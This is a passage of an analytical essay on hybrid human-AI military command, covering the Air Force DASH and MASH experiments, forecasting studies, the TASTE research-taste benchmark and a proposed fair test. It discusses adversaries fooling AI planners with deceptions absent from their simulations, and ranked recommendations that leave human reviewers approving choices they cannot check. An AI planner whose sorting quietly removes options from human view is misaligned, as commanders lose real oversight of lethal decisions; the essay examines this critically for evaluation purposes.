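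The main difficulty is the number of trials needed. Each arrangement needs about 55 trials with an exploit to give the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a staff that defeats half the exploits from one that defeats three-quarters. If the exploit appears in one scenario in twenty, that means 1,100 scenarios per arrangement, or 55 staffs playing twenty each. Organisers will want to use the exploit more often to save money, but officers who meet a trick in every second scenario will be looking for it. The exercise would then overstate how well they would do in a war where the enemy uses it once.

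## Whether war leaves more room for human judgement than chess

Officers who miss an exploit may still contribute in other ways, because war differs from chess. A commander sees only part of the situation, the enemy can do things that no rulebook lists, people disagree about what would count as success, and nobody fights the same campaign often enough to learn from repetition. These differences should favour the human, but war can also demand far more decisions than chess, and much faster, which should favour the machine.

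### What a simulation leaves out

Hidden information alone has not kept people ahead of machines. Kasparov noticed in 2010 that programs were improving at poker. In 2024 Black and Darken listed AI successes in no-limit Texas hold 'em and in StarCraft II, a computer war game in which players cannot see most of what the enemy is doing.

A program can handle hidden information by giving each possible situation a probability and revising the probabilities as reports come in. Suppose the planner of the brigade defending the river starts with even odds on a northern or a southern attack. In its simulations, heavy radio traffic in the north accompanied 90% of northern attacks and 10% of southern ones. When it detects such traffic, it puts the chance of a northern attack at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the enemy actually fakes the traffic in half of its southern attacks, the right figure is 0.9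 / (0.9 + 0.55), or 62%, and the brigade should probably hold its reserve back. The second calculation is no harder than the first, but the planner gets the answer wrong because its simulations did not include trucks transmitting fake radio traffic.

The larger obstacle is therefore that war is open-ended. Black and Darken point out that competitive games have fixed rules and defined parameters, and that programs trained on small wargames had so far struggled with larger and more complex ones. In the US Air Force's 2025 planning experiments, the simulation could not fully represent even the weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

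People, too, think of only a few possible moves. Black and Darken argue for AI by quoting the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that nobody can list the things that would not occur to them. In one of the Air Force experiments, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger realised that he always thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. The software was meant to suggest such options. War's open-endedness is a good reason to consult both officers and machines, but it doesn't settle which should decide.

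### The DASH experiments

The Air Force began the series in 2025 as DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams at an unclassified centre in Las Vegas build AI tools for one step of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Battle managers then try the tools in simulated combat. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version, called MASH, that linked tools for three steps.

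| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | Result with AI | What the Air Force compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Spot what needs action | Baseline run | About seven times faster, no more mistakes | People, then people with tools |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds, about as accurate | People, and people with tools |
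| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Produce courses of action | 19 minutes, 48% usable | Under a minute, 97% usable for the best tool | People, and AI tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked steps | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | Five or six taskings in that time | People, then people with tools |

Some of the improvement in the first result may have come from practice. According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers fought a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software.

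In the second experiment, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to an official account, Henley's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). It also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters in September that some of the plans weren't viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his remarks with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release a few days earlier.

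In the third experiment, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft whose home base had been damaged and protect a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 48% of the human plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best tool's plans.

The Air Force judged the proposals, and in a forerunner of the series the judges came from the same office that ran the tests, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. The 97% is the share of proposals that evaluators accepted, not the share of battles won. In the river example, an evaluator who saw only the radio reports would have approved the plan to send the reserve north.

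The 48% probably understates what trained staffs can do. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, says in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that the scenarios deliberately took people outside their normal training. They had one hour, about 20 pages of new material and unclassified stand-ins for the data they usually work with. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The AI tools received the same briefing, but the company behind the best one had reformatted all of it for its software beforehand. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical crews. It would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with typical crews.

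The larger gap in the results is the lack of a score for people and AI working together. DASH 2 compared people with and without the tools, but the published accounts give no accuracy figure for the plans crews finally chose with AI help. DASH 3 scored people and AI tools separately. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's proposals "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If crews improved on those proposals, that was synergy, but no published figure shows whether they did.

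The override inequality suggests that the missing figure could show either a gain or a loss from human review. The invented reviewer, who corrects 60% of a machine's errors and spoils 5% of its sound choices, would raise the share of valid plans from 70% to about 84% with the DASH 2 tool that was valid 70% of the time, but would lower it from 97% to 94% with the best DASH 3 tool. Both estimates are generous to the human because they assume that the reviewer replaces a rejected faulty plan with a valid one, and fewer than half of the crews' own plans in DASH 3 were valid.

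That calculation treats a plan as one decision, but a plan is the product of many. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use. If each step were right 97% of the time, errors were independent and no later step corrected them, only 67% of finished plans would be free of error. An officer who checks the finished plan could have much more to correct than the result for a single step suggests. MASH was the first experiment to link several steps, but when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared, the Air Force was still analysing the data, and the only result Ohlund reported was faster decisions.

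### More plans than anyone can read

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, which would take an officer 25 minutes to review at five seconds each. In the DASH 2 test, a new problem came up about every three minutes. Nobody can review that many solutions in that time, so officers see the top of a ranked list. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes software that ranked the available weapons and often gave its reasons. Software that ranks the options makes most of the decision, even if an officer approves the result.

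Air Force officers describe this as a move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund says that a person in the loop helps to build the decision, while a person on the loop receives recommendations the computer has already sorted and makes "some final decisions". The commander of the unit that hosts the experiments said in the same article that a human would always have the last word. But that person may not know which options the computer left out.

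Faster tools do not have to leave less time for human review. At MASH, one captain's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking. With the tools, it completed five or six in that time, about ten minutes each. The team could instead have done one tasking and spent 40 minutes checking it. An army chooses how to divide the time it saves between making more decisions and making better ones, but an enemy that uses all its saved time to make more decisions will push the army towards doing the same. This is the hyperwar argument applied to staffs, and it holds wherever completing another tasking is worth more than checking one.

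Similar tools are coming to ground combat. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) shows that a computer can generate and simulate alternative plans during a battle. If the full analysis would take too long, the method can show the commander evaluations as they come in, so the search can stop at any point. The paper leaves open how the commander should work with the system, which is the central question for hybrid command.

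Reports from operations do not yet show whether war leaves more room for human judgement than chess. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited a machine-learning tool with saving many aircraft in Epic Fury, a US combat operation (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). This is a commander's estimate with no comparison group, and protecting aircraft is a narrower job than planning a campaign. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) lists new doctrine, training and permissions among the things the Air Force needs before its officers can routinely work with AI agents.

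### Judgement without quick feedback

A battle manager in an exercise learns the same day whether a plan worked, but a general planning a campaign may wait months and may never learn what a rejected plan would have achieved. The closest civilian counterpart to campaign planning is forecasting world events, because forecasters also deal with rare events, incomplete information and people who react to one another.

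*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, reports that in open forecasting tournaments AI systems beat the general public, roughly match active human forecasters and still trail teams of top professionals. It also reports projections that AI will reach the top human level within one to two years. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the best AI systems are approaching superforecasters, the small group of people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. The rarity of a political event therefore gives only the best human forecasters a lead over AI, and that lead is small and shrinking.

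A forecaster who has fallen behind can still help. When Aitchison and colleagues combined the predictions of different language models, they found that many leading models made much the same errors, so adding another similar model gained little. Grok 4 helped more than its accuracy alone would suggest, because its errors were less like the others'. The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose the AI's forecasts have a typical error σ_A, the human's have a larger error σ_H, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If neither is biased, giving the human some weight in an average improves on the AI alone exactly when

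ρ < σ_A / σ_H

If the human's errors are twice as large as the machine's, adding the human's forecast improves accuracy only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the best mix gives the human about 11% of the weight and reduces the average squared error by about 4% compared with the machine alone. At 0.6, the army should ignore the human's forecast.

Chess moves cannot be averaged, since a player cannot make 89% of one move and 11% of another. Most military orders cannot be averaged either, because a reserve split between two places may lose in both. But the forecast behind an order can be averaged. A brigade could ask officers for the probability of a northern attack before they see the planner's estimate, and then combine the two estimates, instead of asking them to approve or reject the planner's order. A weaker partner would then seldom overturn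 a sound choice completely. Setting the weights still requires a record of past forecasts, and campaigns supply few.

Measurements of people and AI forecasting together have the same gap as the DASH results. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites an experiment in which people forecast better with an AI than alone, which is augmentation but not necessarily synergy, because the team may not have outperformed the AI alone. The paper itself studies people who build forecasting programs for tournaments. They use their judgement to design the program's research, reasoning and evaluation, much as operators of unaided chess engines use theirs to prepare the openings and hardware.

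Some evidence favours human judgement in unusual cases. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes research on sales forecasting in which AI did particularly well where data were frequent, while rare or unexpected situations still needed human judgement. Military campaigns are also rare, but a general usually can't see the results quickly and learn from them, as a sales manager can.

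People also disagree about what a good result would be. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied such a case by asking AI models to choose between proposals for AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. No quick experiment shows which proposal is better, so the answer key came from the preferences of experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Among choices they felt strongly about after discussion, agreement was 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

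The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score within about ten points of 50%, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both rank among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable used little computation and no web search, so the test may understate the abilities of both.

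Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. An AI planner with the same tendency would favour the plan that most closely follows the wording of the commander's intent over the one most likely to work. Eighteen pairs are too few to expect this tendency in AI planners, but the result is a reason to test for it.

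Other recent results are similar to TASTE's. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research ideas from AI models with papers that scientists later published. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI judged the AI proposals that matched none of these papers to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than the papers that matched no AI proposal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

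TASTE scores models by their agreement with people, so it cannot show that the people are right, and these people hardly agreed with one another until they had talked. How much this matters depends on what the commander is deciding. No outside fact can settle whether to hold a town for the sake of its inhabitants or give it up to save the brigade, and that decision belongs to the people accountable for it. Whether the town can be held is a question of fact that fighting the enemy will settle, so agreement among officers counts for much less. Disputed aims give people a lasting role in setting the purpose of a plan, but they don't show that people are better at carrying it out.

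### Campaign planning and air defence

The most direct link between chess and war is the time available for each decision. Scharre expected people to need more and more time per move to contribute anything. Correspondence players, who have days per move, should therefore have stayed useful longest, although the draws in recent finals make it hard to tell whether they still have an advantage. If the analogy held, campaign staffs, which have the most time to decide, would be the last to lose their value, but would eventually lose it too.

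The chess analogy is too pessimistic about human judgement in one respect. A correspondence player can use extra days only for more analysis, because the whole position is already on the board, but a military staff can use an extra day to gather new facts, such as a drone's pictures of the southern bank or a prisoner's account of where the boats are. The AI planner can use those facts too, but somebody has to ask for them first. An officer who asks about bridging equipment is useful because the drone is then sent south, even if the planner is better at reading the pictures.

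| | Air defence | Battle management | Campaign planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a decision | Seconds | Minutes | Days or weeks |
| Cases for the AI to learn from | Many tests and simulated attacks | Simulations with gaps, such as weather | Few comparable campaigns |
| Aim | Stop the missile | Commander's intent, set beforehand | Often disputed |
| Feedback to officers | Immediate | Same day, in exercises | Late or never |
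| Where people can help most | Setting limits and switching the system off | Checking the finished plan | Setting aims, asking for missing facts |

Hybrid command is safer in campaign planning than in air defence, mainly because an hour's review does little harm there and the AI has had the least practice. In air defence, an operator with seconds to decide mostly adds delay, and the Patriot crews of 2003 show that the operator's approval may be worth little. People do more good beforehand, by deciding which aircraft corridors the system must never fire into.

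Two things reduce the advantage. First, officers planning campaigns get too little feedback for anyone to tell whether their overrides help, so hybrid command may look safest where nobody can measure how well it works. Second, a campaign consists of thousands of smaller decisions, each with a time limit. A staff that spends a week on the aim of an offensive and then approves 300 taskings a day without reading them is using hybrid command for the aim but deferring fully to the machine on the taskings, where an enemy would look for weaknesses to exploit.

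### A fair test of hybrid command

A fair test needs to compare AI alone, staff alone and both together in the same experiment. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed both the baseline runs and those with the vendors' tools in real time. To test the AI alone, the Air Force would only have to add runs in which the AI's first-ranked plan goes out unedited. A fourth set of runs could give the AI the extra minutes that the staff spends on review, since longer search may improve its plans more than staff review does.

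The test should score how each plan performs in a simulated battle against a live opponent, not the plan itself. The clock should run while the staff deliberates, so that slow review puts the staff at a disadvantage. Every arm should face the same scenarios with the same reports. To avoid the practice effect in DASH 1, each arm should have different staffs, or the same staffs should work in every arm in a varied order. The organisers should choose the AI tool before the test rather than report the best of seven afterwards. The staffs that use it need several weeks of practice with feedback, because testing a team new to the tool would show little about hybrid command.

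As in the exercise with planner exploits, the opponent should have time to study a copy of the planner. It should also be allowed to try anything an umpire accepts, including tricks the simulation does not contain, because an opponent limited to the simulation's moves would be bound by fixed rules, as in chess. For a fair comparison, it should spend as long studying the human staffs, whose doctrine and habits an enemy can also exploit. After the first round, each side should adapt and fight again, since one round would measure only whether the first trick worked. The umpires should not know which arm they are judging, though they may still rule more favourably on tricks that an officer would have thought of.

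The results should include the worst defeats as well as the average, because the case for a human check depends on those defeats. They should also count missed chances. In its solicitation for the course-of-action experiment, posted on BidNet Direct, the Air Force asked how many decision opportunities the tools would recognise or miss, which the share of valid plans does not measure.

The number of battles needed limits what such a test can find. Each arm needs about 385 battles to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a side that wins 50% of its battles from one that wins 60%. If each of the two arms that use people has sixteen staffs, and each staff fights four short battles a day, that takes about six days. It would take longer in practice, because battles fought by the same staff are not independent. Brigades could manage this, but 385 campaigns would be too many to run.

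For campaign planning, an army could instead record forecasts during exercises and real operations. Before seeing the planner's proposal, the staff would write down what it expects the enemy to do, with probabilities. The army would record the planner's own probabilities at the same time, and the combined estimate after review. Once the outcomes were known, it would score all three by the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A campaign yields one victory or defeat but hundreds of such forecasts, so within a year or two the army would know whether its officers were adding anything to the planner's picture of the enemy, and the officers would get feedback they otherwise lack in campaign planning. The records would be less useful for judging the choice of plan, because rejected plans are never carried out. They would also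 have to stay secret, since an enemy who obtained them would learn which of its deceptions had worked.
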